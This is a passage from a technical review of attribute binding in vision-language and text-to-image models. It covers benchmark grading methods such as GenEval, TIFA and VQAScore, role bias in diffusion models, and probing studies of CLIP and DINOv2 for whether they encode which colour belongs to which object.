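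Higher image resolution helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues measured how much information CLIP's image vectors held about which features belonged together, beyond what could be inferred from the features alone. Raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels increased this from 47.7% to 56.4% for flat coloured shapes, but only from 68.1% to 68.5% for 3D scenes. Overlap between objects mattered more in 3D. DINOv2's score fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and objects hid more of one another.

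Training data could also be a cause, since few photographs show fifty scattered letters. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, and a hundred examples improved its performance substantially. The examples had at most 49 distractors, but performance also improved on displays with 50 to 99, so part of the original problem was too little training on this kind of task.

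Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately whether a target was present among 49 distractors, and it became nearly perfect. But it did worse when the picture had several targets, which should have been easier, so it had probably learned a shortcut. Campbell and colleagues had predicted something like this, because they think training can reduce interference only by replacing compositional codes with ones that generalise less well. Burden and colleagues' result counts against a strong version of this view, but not decisively. All their digits were the same colour, so GPT-4o had to learn how the lines of a 2 fit together but didn't have to pair colours with shapes.

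### Newer models

Leading models have since become much better at simple searches. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026), Wick asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, the older GPT-4o and o4-mini were right 50% and 54% of the time, about chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90% of the time when it answered immediately and 98% when it could reason first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 98%, and blurring the letters didn't make them miss the target.

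Interference may still be present but lead the models to reason more rather than make more errors. When the target was a red T, GPT-5.5 used about 5 more reasoning tokens for each extra letter. When colour alone marked the target, the number of tokens hardly changed. People's search times follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 usually used only about five tokens per picture and was just as accurate, so long reasoning isn't always necessary. It is hard to say what Opus was doing instead, because token counts don't measure how a model processes the image itself.

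Other visual tasks remain difficult. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 elementary questions, a little over half of them with pictures. The best five, all from OpenAI and Google, got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

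Some of these could be binding errors. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model that gives the colour of the fourth letter has identified a colour correctly but attached it to the wrong letter. The benchmark has no category for binding, so the published figures don't separate this mistake from misreading a colour. The categories are also approximate, because a language model assigned them, and a second model agreed on 84% of cases. Miscounts might come from interference between similar objects, but partly hidden or overlapping objects also contributed to 16% of the failures.

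The 73% is a share of wrong answers, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered incorrectly only 2.2% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

If the interference account is right and reasoning lets a model go through objects one at a time, reasoning should help a lot with counting. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models answered every version of a question correctly on every try. Raising the reasoning effort improved this by 28.5 percentage points for questions about following strict instructions, but by only 4.9 points for identifying colours and 1.9 for counting objects. This result fits poorly with the interference account but doesn't rule it out, because a model can reason at length in words without looking at each object again.

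Kelly and colleagues left image generation out of the benchmark to keep the answers easy to grade, so it provides no evidence about image generators. They suggest extending it to generated images to see whether failures of counting, spatial relations and attribute binding make those models unreliable too.

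## How to tell a binding error from other errors

A picture can have the wrong colours for reasons other than a binding error. The model may have left out an object, it may be unable to draw that colour on that object, or it may have given the object its usual colour. The program that grades the picture can also be wrong.

### What a fair test needs

An image shows little about binding unless both objects are in it. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether both objects appear separately from whether their colours are right, using prompts for two objects with no colours specified, one coloured object, and two objects in different colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both objects for only 51% of the two-object prompts that mentioned no colours, so even with perfect binding it would probably have got only about half of the two-colour prompts right.

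The model must also be able to produce each attribute when there is only one object. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave a single object the right colour 85% of the time. If adding a second object made colours no harder to get right, the model should have got about 0.51 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 37% of the two-colour prompts right, but it got 17%. The table shows the same calculation for three other models, including IF-XL, an open model from DeepFloyd.

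| Model | Draws both objects | Colours one object correctly | Expected with two colours | Actual with two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 76% | 22% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 85% | 37% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 85% | 53% | 23% |
| IF-XL | 74% | 81% | 49% | 35% |

The gap between the last two columns is a rough measure of trouble with binding. Stable Diffusion XL drew both objects as often as IF-XL did, but it fell 30 points short of the expected score, compared with 14 for IF-XL. The measure is rough because it assumes that the failures are independent, and a colour word might itself make a model more likely to drop an object.

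Each prompt also needs a swapped version, so that the usual colours of things can't help the model with both.

Finally, the test should record which wrong attribute appeared. GenEval uses 11 colours, so an object with a randomly chosen wrong colour would match the other object's colour about one time in ten. Only matches beyond that rate are evidence of binding errors. Psychologists make the same correction for guessing when they count illusory conjunctions. Ghosh and colleagues' records showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more prone than IF-XL to give one object the other's colour, a difference that couldn't be seen from the overall scores alone.

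### One picture, three explanations

Suppose the prompt is "a blue banana and a yellow cup", and the picture shows a yellow banana and a yellow cup. This meets the definition of a binding error, and it is also an omission, because there is no blue. There are at least three ways it could have happened:

- The cup's yellow leaked onto the banana.
- The model lost the word "blue" once it had a second object to deal with, and gave the banana a default colour.
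- The model registered "blue", but its expectation that bananas are yellow was stronger.

Other prompts can help to tell these apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Prompt | Yellow leaked | "Blue" got lost | Expectation won |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blue banana | blue banana | blue banana | yellow banana |
| a blue banana and a green cup | green banana | yellow banana | yellow banana |
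| a blue suitcase and a yellow cup | yellow suitcase | suitcase in some common colour | blue suitcase |

The model would have to generate many pictures from each prompt, since each picture starts from different random noise. The causes can also combine. The word "blue" might be enough to override the banana's usual yellow when the banana is alone, but not when there is also a cup. The suitcase prompt would still help in that case, because suitcases have no single usual colour.

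### Finding the objects and naming their colours

GenEval grades a two-colour prompt as follows:

1. A detector called Mask2Former finds the objects in the picture and outlines each one. It learned to do this from COCO, a set of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.
2. If either of the requested objects is missing, the picture fails.
3. The program crops the picture to each object in turn and paints everything outside the object's outline grey.
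4. CLIP compares each crop with captions such as "a photo of a blue banana", one for every colour, and picks the best match.
5. The picture passes if both colours are right.

The yellow banana would fail at the last step, and the program would note that the banana was yellow instead of blue.

The cropping and grey paint are necessary because CLIP also makes binding errors. Ghosh and colleagues compared CLIP's colour judgements with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two-colour prompts, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole picture and 0.49 when it was given one object on grey. Kappa between two people was 0.65.

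A much simpler method, CLIPScore, did almost as well at 0.47. It measures how close CLIP's vector for the whole picture is to its vector for the prompt, and Ghosh and colleagues chose the pass/fail cutoff that worked best for it. CLIPScore is poor at binding, but many of the failures were probably missing objects, which a judge can notice without matching attributes to objects. High agreement with people on "binding prompts" therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge can recognise a binding error.

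Across all six of GenEval's tasks, the program's verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures, while people agreed with each other on 88%. The program had trouble with clip art, overlapping objects of the same kind, and objects with holes, where the background can show through and change the colour label. It also can't detect colour leaking into the scenery, because it paints the scenery grey, so a picture of a red apple and a blue cup would pass even if the tablecloth under them had wrongly turned red.

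### Asking questions about the picture

Other methods ask a vision language model about the picture. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses one question for each pair of object and attribute. For "a green bench and a red car", a model called BLIP answers "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of its probabilities of "yes". If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.09, so one good object can't make up for a bad one.

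A "no" to the question "a green bench?" could mean that the bench is red, that it is brown, or that there is no bench, and only the first is a binding error.

A model can also satisfy some of the prompts by relying on what it has learned to expect of the objects. One shape prompt is "a rectangular clock and a long bench", and most benches are long anyway. For textures, Huang and colleagues listed the objects that each material suits and combined them at random, producing prompts such as "A rubber ball and a plastic bottle". The swapped version, a plastic ball and a rubber bottle, could never come up because neither combination is on the list.

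*TIFA* (2023) splits the prompt up further. A language model writes questions about the prompt, along with the answers that would be right for a correct picture. A second model answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the share of answers that match. The benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. For the picture with the yellow banana, the questions might be whether there is a banana, whether there is a cup, whether the banana is blue and whether the cup is yellow. The picture would score 75% even though it gets the banana's color wrong, which was the only difficult part of the prompt.

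In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), experts checked TIFA's questions for 30 prompts and judged that only 78.5% asked about a single fact and only 65.4% were unique. Duplicate questions give one part of the prompt extra weight. The models that answered the questions also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

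In the Davidsonian Scene Graph method, a language model lists the separate facts in the prompt, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and marks which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the program skips "Is the motorcycle blue?" This separates missing objects from wrong colours, which is useful for studying binding. However, it doesn't identify a swap. If the prompt asks for a blue banana and a yellow cup, answering "no" to "Is the banana blue?" doesn't show that the banana is yellow, the colour meant for the cup.

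The method also depends on the model that answers the questions. The best of the three that Cho and colleagues tried, Google's PaLI, gave the same answer as people on 83.6% of colour questions but only 59.1% of questions about material and 53.9% about shape. Some of these disagreements came from vague wording, since people also disagreed with one another about whether something was "roundish". PaLI gave higher scores than people did overall, rating three image models at 81 to 84% when people rated them at 59 to 66%.

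The simplest of these methods is VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024). The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a single question, whether the picture shows the whole prompt. This method doesn't need a language model to write questions, but a low score doesn't show what went wrong.

Putting the prompt in the question may also bias the answer. Hayes and colleagues found that, in some categories, vision language models were more likely to approve a picture if they had seen the prompt. Their benchmark, FineGRAIN, avoids this by asking open questions. If the prompt asks for three dogs, a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", a vision language model answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. An open question about the banana's colour would get the answer "yellow",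 which a test of binding needs to record.

Hayes and colleagues compared FineGRAIN and VQAScore with human labels on prompts that at least one of their five image models got right and at least one got wrong. FineGRAIN matched the human labels 67.4% of the time and VQAScore 57.7%. VQAScore did much better on colour binding, at 84%, so its weakness is mostly in other categories.

FineGRAIN has 27 categories of failure, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts in each, but a prompt may not isolate the failure its category is named for. One of the texture binding prompts asks for a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper, and a model might be unable to draw a sea of sandpaper even without the boat.

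### When the judge falls behind

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues checked whether GenEval still worked. They used eight image models to generate pictures for all 553 prompts, and used six of those models to generate pictures for longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people judged each picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table compares the results for five of the models on the original prompts.

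| Model | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval underrated Gemini by 17.7 points and ranked it below Qwen-Image, although people slightly preferred Gemini. Researchers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, much smaller than this error. On the longer prompts, people scored Gemini at 96.7%, so the benchmark had almost nothing left to measure.

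Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in the pictures. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables are usually shown from above with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by the newer model Bagel as a bench, so Bagel was marked wrong on a prompt it had got right. As models produce pictures less like those the detector has seen, it rejects more of the correct ones, and a model's score can fall even when its pictures improve.

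But the gap would grow even if the detector got no worse. GenEval originally disagreed with people on 17% of pictures. If it made mistakes at that rate on good and bad pictures alike, a model that got 42.5% of its pictures right would score about 45%, because the mistakes would roughly cancel out. A model that got 93.1% right would score about 78%, because it would have few bad pictures for GenEval to pass by mistake, so nearly all the mistakes would lower its score. These figures are close to the real ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini.

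This can't be the whole explanation, because people rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, yet GenEval underrated Gemini by far more. A test of VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, gives better evidence that judges become outdated. Kamath and colleagues measured how well each version ranked good pictures above bad ones, which doesn't depend on how many good pictures there are. Each version did well on image models older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Checking pictures against one atom of the prompt at a time reduced the problem.

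People's judgements aren't a fixed standard either. People scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57% in Ghosh and colleagues' study and 42.5% in Kamath and colleagues', which asked different questions. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 annotations using four sets of instructions, and found that an automatic measure could do better under one set than under another.

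The audit's totals combine all six tasks, so they don't isolate GenEval's error on binding. But GenEval marks a two-colour picture as failed whenever its detector misses an object, so some apparent binding errors in recent models are probably detector errors.

### Learned expectations that look like binding errors

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* shows how an expectation can produce what looks like a binding error. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2 to choose between captions. They added noise to a picture, had the model predict the noise with each caption, and took the caption with the smallest prediction error as its choice. For a picture of a strawberry next to a banana, the right caption was "a red strawberry and another object", and a caption with a yellow strawberry counted as a binding error.

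| Pictures | Right when the object is alone | Right with a second object | Chose the second object's attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in natural colours | 78% | 21% | 64% |
| Fruit in unnatural colours | 100% | 62% | 34% |
| Objects of different shapes | 81% | 55% | 45% |
| Objects of different materials | 37% | 8% | 16% |

The model did much worse with familiar colours, although we might expect them to make the task easier. One proposed explanation is that the model associates "strawberry" with red, which leaves the word "yellow" free to account for the banana. If so, this association contributed to the wrong answer.

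The natural and unnatural pictures may differ in more than colour, because the unnatural ones came from DALL-E 3 while the natural ones followed an earlier dataset. The 34% also doesn't measure only binding errors. If a picture shows a purple carrot and an orange aubergine, a model that answers "orange carrot" may have taken the colour from the aubergine or from how carrots usually look.

The materials show why each attribute needs a test on its own. The study's summary measure of bias is

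(share of wrong pairings − share of right pairings + 1) / 2

where 0.5 means that both are equally common. Materials score 0.54, which looks nearly unbiased. But the model recognised only 37% of materials when the object was alone, and with two objects about three quarters of its answers matched neither of them. It mostly couldn't tell what things were made of, so its answers say little about binding.

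The researchers also had the model redraw a picture of a table and a round clock. When the caption described a square table, the clock became squarer and the table hardly changed. When they removed the shape from the caption, the clock stayed as it was, so the word "square" must have caused the change. When the caption described a round table, nothing visibly changed, because the clock was already round. A test can therefore miss leakage if the second object already has the attribute.

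Models can also reverse who does what to match a more familiar scene. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) reports that models asked for scenes such as "mouse chasing cat" usually produced the familiar version, in this case a cat chasing a mouse. Its benchmark, RoleBench, has ten actions, each with a familiar and a reversed version.

RoleBench tests roles rather than attributes. A banana can be blue whatever else is in the picture, but chasing is a relation between two animals. Reversing it changes which animal is the chaser but not either animal's colour, shape or material. Roles are also measured differently. A program can check a banana's colour from a crop of the banana, but to determine which animal is chasing the other, it needs both animals' positions, poses and gaze.

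Malakouti and Kovashka used VQAScore to score every picture against both the familiar and the reversed caption. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for familiar prompts averaged 84.0 on the familiar caption and 57.7 on the reversed one. Its pictures for reversed prompts averaged 79.7 and 56.6, so reversing the prompt made little difference. DALL-E 3 did slightly better. Reversing the prompt raised its score on the reversed caption from 60.6 to 68.9, but those pictures still scored higher on the familiar caption, at 84.9.

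The models succeeded with "mouse chasing boy", which is also an unusual scene, so their failure on "mouse chasing cat" probably doesn't mean that they ignore word order or can't draw a mouse as a chaser. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that "mouse chasing cat" fails because its reverse is so common. They inferred this from which prompts worked. The published version, *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025), gives a more cautious explanation, in which the familiar reverse is one cause and the rarity of the scene itself is another.

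They tried to fix this using related prompts that the model already gets right. To teach "mouse chasing cat", they generated pictures of a mouse chasing other things and of other characters chasing a cat, kept the ones with the roles the right way round, and trained Stable Diffusion XL on them. The familiar caption's lead in VQAScore over the requested one fell from 23.1 points to 7.9, and people preferred the new pictures to the original model's 69% of the time. However, the requested caption's score rose by only 1.3 points, so most of the change came from pictures looking less like the familiar scene. VQAScore is also a weak measure of who is doing what to whom, since the difference between its two scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.49.

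They also trained a single model on six of the actions. On reversed scenes of those actions, the familiar caption's lead fell from 19.5 points to 1.4. For feeding and kissing, which the model wasn't trained on, the lead fell only from 38.3 to 36.4, so the model had learned to reverse particular actions without learning much about roles in general.

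## Whether models hold the pairing and fail to use it

When a model puts a colour on the wrong object, the picture doesn't show where the pairing went wrong. The model's internal vectors may never have recorded which colour belonged to which object, or they may have recorded it and the later steps that turn them into an answer or a picture failed to use it. The repair depends on which of these happened. If a text encoder's output lacks the pairing, nothing downstream can recover it, and developers have to retrain or replace the encoder. If the pairing is there, a small change to whatever reads the vectors might be enough.

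Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, because researchers can examine its image and text encoders separately. Each encoder produces a single vector, and CLIP scores a match by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

### CLIP as a bag of words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested models on 28,748 cases, each with a photograph, a correct caption and a caption with the attributes swapped. For a photograph of a crouched cat by an open door, the wrong caption described the cat as open and the door as crouched. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another model, BLIP, reached 88%, though the wording alone may have partly helped it, since an open cat and a crouched door are unlikely in any photograph.

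The researchers blame CLIP's training. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption, and the batch almost never contains the same caption with its attributes swapped, so recognising a cat and a door is usually enough to find the match. To check that models can do without the pairing, the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in standard matching tests, and most models did only slightly worse.

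*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes and labels that each name one object. For a yellow sphere and a red cube, the options might be a yellow sphere, a yellow cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a purple cylinder. A model that treats the scene as a bag of words can rule out the last two but has to guess among the other three, so it would score 33%. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) extended this test and found that CLIP scored between 22% and 35% on different sets of scenes. When the wrong options were unrelated objects, CLIP scored 70% to 93%, so it could recognise the colours and shapes.

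One objection to testing CLIP with labels that name one object is that it learned to match whole captions. If a scene contains a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" describes something about both objects, while the correct label "yellow sphere" describes only one. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) therefore used full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". CLIP still chose the correct caption only 50 to 56% of the time.

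### Probing each encoder separately

Comparing an image with a caption can't show whether the pairing is missing from the image vector, the text vector, or neither. Koishigarina and colleagues probed each vector separately. For every type of object, they trained a linear classifier, which uses only weighted sums of the vector's numbers, to predict that object's colour. The "cube" probe, for example, had to predict "red" for a red cube and a blue sphere, and "blue" for a blue cube and a red sphere.

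The researchers used three sets of two-object scenes: the coloured shapes of CLEVR and the rendered animals of PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or covered in grass, and the animal on the right is always red or made of stone, so a probe can infer the attribute from the position. They made PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

| Scenes | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Right caption after a linear map |
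|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

The probes nearly always recovered the pairing from either the image vector or the text vector, but CLIP could barely use it when comparing the two. The text result is weaker evidence than it seems because every caption followed the same template, so the probe could have relied on word order.

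The last column shows a test of whether the two encoders record the pairing in incompatible ways. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged but multiplied each text vector by a matrix before comparing it with the image vector. They trained the matrix, which has about 590,000 numbers, on correct and swapped captions. Accuracy on held-out CLEVR scenes rose from 58% to 95%. No matrix can separate two captions that have the same vector, so CLIP's text vectors must already have differed in a way that reflected the pairing.

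The matrix has so far produced near-complete recovery only on simple rendered scenes, and it helped much less on real photographs. It raised CLIP's score on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test from 63% to 69%, while retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions gave a score of 71%.

### A bag of words that kept some of the pairing

A probe might succeed just because the vectors are long and contain a lot of information. To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues deliberately built a bag-of-words model by resetting CLIP's encoders to random weights and training them only to identify which colours were present, without linking the colours to objects. Probes on the resulting CLEVR vectors scored 66% for images and 85% for text, well below their scores on the real CLIP.

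These scores are still too high for a pure bag of words. Each of the two objects in a CLEVR scene gets one of eight colours at random, so they share a colour in about one scene in eight. A probe that knew only which colours were present would get those scenes right and half of the others:

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 56%

The encoders must have kept some of the pairing even though their training never required it. This is especially clear for text, at 85%.

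Untrained networks also keep some information about the pairing. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained probes to identify whole objects, such as a red cube, from the vectors produced by encoders with random weights. The probes were right 60% of the time for text and 71% for images. A random network mixes up its input but doesn't necessarily erase any of it.

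So a probe's score needs to be compared with more than chance, which is 12.5% for eight colours. CLIP's image probes still score well above the deliberate bag of words, at 96% against 66%. Its text probes lead by only 15 points, and much of the information they recover may remain simply because nothing removed it.

Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a search task like the one the vision language models failed. A linear classifier used CLIP's image vector to detect whether there was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. They regard this as further evidence of binding, but the two-object probes are better evidence. The classifier could solve the search task from a vector that encoded only the number of red objects and the number of cubes, since these differ only when a red sphere is present.

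### Why the two encoders disagree

Adding up the codes for separate features loses the pairing, but adding up codes for whole objects need not. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly

vector(red cube) + vector(blue sphere)

The sum of the vectors for "red cube" and "blue sphere" differs from the sum for "blue cube" and "red sphere" as long as the vector for "red cube" is not just the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube". In CLIP, it differs from that sum only modestly. Sums of object vectors explained up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors and 92% in its text vectors, while sums of single-feature vectors explained 71% and 84%. Most of each vector therefore reflects which features are present, which helps to explain why a swapped caption matches so well.

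The probes use the small remainder. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the object vectors from the image vectors, the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell from 96% to 1%. When they subtracted only the single-feature vectors, accuracy was still 85%.

CLIP also doesn't seem to build its object vectors by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the colours and shapes in it, then tested them on scenes made only of new combinations. With enough training data, the predicted vectors had the right separate features more than 80% of the time, but for CLIP's image vectors they had the right objects at most 20% of the time. Training on other red things and other cubes wasn't enough for the networks to predict CLIP's vector for a red cube. If CLIP's image and text encoders each represent red cubes in their own irregular way,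 there is little reason for their vectors to match.

The earlier probes and the linear map avoided this difficulty. Their test scenes were new, but the combinations in them, such as a red cube, had already appeared in training next to other objects. After Pearson and colleagues trained CLIP on their scenes, it scored 76 to 79% on familiar combinations and 23 to 56% on new ones. ViLT, which processes the image and the words together in one network, scored nearly 100% on familiar combinations and 83 to 92% on new ones.

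Separate encoders can learn a more general rule, though. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, giving both encoders lists of symbols instead of real pictures and captions. The largest set had 125,000 possible objects. Encoders that had seen 30% of them did worse than chance at recognising the rest, while those that had seen 40% were nearly perfect. The encoders that generalised tended to combine features by multiplying them, much as Smolensky proposed.

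### Measuring the pairing in bits

Accuracy depends on the question a probe has to answer, so it is hard to compare across tests. Huang and colleagues, whose probes of DINOv2 found products of colour and shape, define a measure that avoids this. They describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros:

- The feature code F has an entry for every feature, which is 1 if that feature is present anywhere in the scene.
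- The object code O has an entry for every possible object, which is 1 if that object is present.

F is a bag of words. O includes the pairing, and anyone who knows O can work out F. If Z is the model's vector for the scene, its binding information is

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty before looking at Z about which objects are present, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

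In scenes with one cube and one sphere, one of them red and the other blue, F is always the same because red, blue, cube and sphere are all present. With the possible objects in the order red cube, blue cube, red sphere, blue sphere, O is either (1, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1, 0). If both are equally common, H(O) is 1 bit. A vector that fully records the pairing contains this whole bit, which is entirely missing from a bag of words.

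In more varied scenes a bag of words gets some undeserved credit. Suppose half the scenes use red and blue as before, and the other half use green and yellow. There are now four equally likely scenes, so H(O) is 2 bits. A bag of words reveals which two colours are present, which is worth 1 bit, and it appears to have half of the binding information without knowing any pairing. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure what Z adds for someone who already knows F:

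I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

For the bag of words this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, out of the 1 bit that F leaves open.

Since nobody can calculate H(O|Z) directly for a large network, Huang and colleagues estimate it from how well probes predict O. An imperfect probe overstates the remaining uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the binding information.

In DINOv2, a spatial token is the vector for one patch of the image, and the summary token is the vector for the whole image. Huang and colleagues showed DINOv2 pictures of 18 objects, for which H(O) was 39.9 bits. Knowing the features accounted for 7.0 bits, and the other 32.9 depended on the pairing.

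| What the probe used | Share of all binding information | Share beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, best probe | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Spatial tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Nearly all the information the linear probe recovered was about which features were present. Even the best probe, a four-layer neural network, recovered less than half of the pairing information from the summary token.

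### From two objects to eighteen

Linear probes recover the pairing almost perfectly from CLIP's single image vector but find almost none of it in DINOv2's summary token. The main reason is probably that the scenes differ in their number of objects. Once the features are known, specifying the pairing takes at most 1 bit for a scene with two objects and 32.9 bits for Huang and colleagues' scenes, which have eighteen. Their best probe found 13.9 of those bits in the summary token, far more than a two-object scene requires.

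Koishigarina and colleagues found the same trend within CLIP. Their image probes were right about 90% of the time in scenes with two objects and about 60% of the time in scenes with many (the maximum was ten). Their text probes stayed above 80%. The researchers suggest that text is easier because it names objects in separate words, while objects in a picture can overlap.

Accuracy also makes a vector look more informative than a measurement in bits does. In the scenes with one cube and one sphere, suppose someone can name the right pairing from a vector 90% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. The vector then contains only about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to specify the pairing.

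The choice of model matters less. On the flat coloured shapes, CLIP held 47.7% of the information beyond the features and DINOv2 held 41.8%. For these tests, Huang and colleagues added an average of the spatial tokens to the summary token, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the table above.

These results suggest that, in scenes with a few familiar objects, CLIP holds the pairing but fails to use it. In a crowded scene, its single vector probably lacks some of the pairing. A vision language model usually receives all the spatial tokens, so its mistakes can't come from losses in the summary token.

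### Which patches belong together

The spatial tokens could keep the pairing by location alone. If the patches that show a cup are red, the colour and the shape are already together. Merker makes a similar argument about the visual cortex. The model would still need to distinguish the cup's patches from those of the apple beside it.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* by training a probe to predict from the vectors of two image patches whether they came from the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2 and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. All of these networks divide images into patches and process them with attention, so the differences must come largely from training.

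Li and colleagues also followed the signal through the layers of DINOv2, using a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers distinguished the individual cars best, and later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A network can therefore hold information about individual objects in its middle layers and lose some of it by the final layer, whose output is what other systems usually use.

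Li and colleagues then shuffled the signal, the part of each vector that the probe used, among the patches of an image and retrained a small component that outlines objects. Its score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave all the patches of an object the same correct signal, the score rose to 37.0%. This is better evidence that the information is useful than a probe's accuracy alone. But they don't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance, and grouping patches is only part of pairing colours with shapes.

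### Describing the wrong colour

Some models can both generate images and answer questions about them, so researchers can ask a model about its own mistakes. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniMore* with the open model BAGEL and a version they had trained further. They generated four images for each of 100 two-colour prompts from GenEval. BAGEL drew both objects in 88.5% of its images but got both colours right in only 53.75%. For a pink broccoli and a red sink, it drew the broccoli green.

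Bai and colleagues then asked each model what colour each object in its images was, without showing it the original prompt. In images with at least one wrong colour, BAGEL correctly described both actual colours 66.7% of the time, and the retrained version did so 72.2% of the time. An inability to recognise colours therefore can't explain most of these failures.

The test doesn't show whether BAGEL still held the pairing of "pink" and "broccoli" when it drew the broccoli green, because the questions were about the finished picture. BAGEL might have lost that pairing while reading the prompt and still described the picture correctly. Asking it which colour the prompt gave to the broccoli would be a more direct test. The green broccoli also looks more like a learned expectation than a binding error, because the other colour in the prompt was red. Some of the apparent agreement could be shared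 mistakes, since another vision language model supplied the "correct" colours.

### What a probe can prove

The pixels of a clear picture contain all the information about which colour goes with which object. In principle, a powerful enough probe could extract it directly from the pixels, and its success would not be evidence about CLIP or DINOv2. Huang and colleagues prove that a network's later layers can preserve or lose this information but can't add to it. A network can make the information easier to extract, however, so a probe's result depends on which operations the probe can perform.

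A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the pairing is missing. If Huang and colleagues had used only linear probes, they would have concluded that DINOv2's summary token held almost no information about the pairing. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a complex probe may perform much of the computation needed to recover it. Every probe is also trained on correct answers to the researcher's exact question, whereas CLIP's training never required it to tell a caption from its swapped version, so little in that training pushed its two encoders to agree on the pairing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may find information that a model's own later steps can't use.

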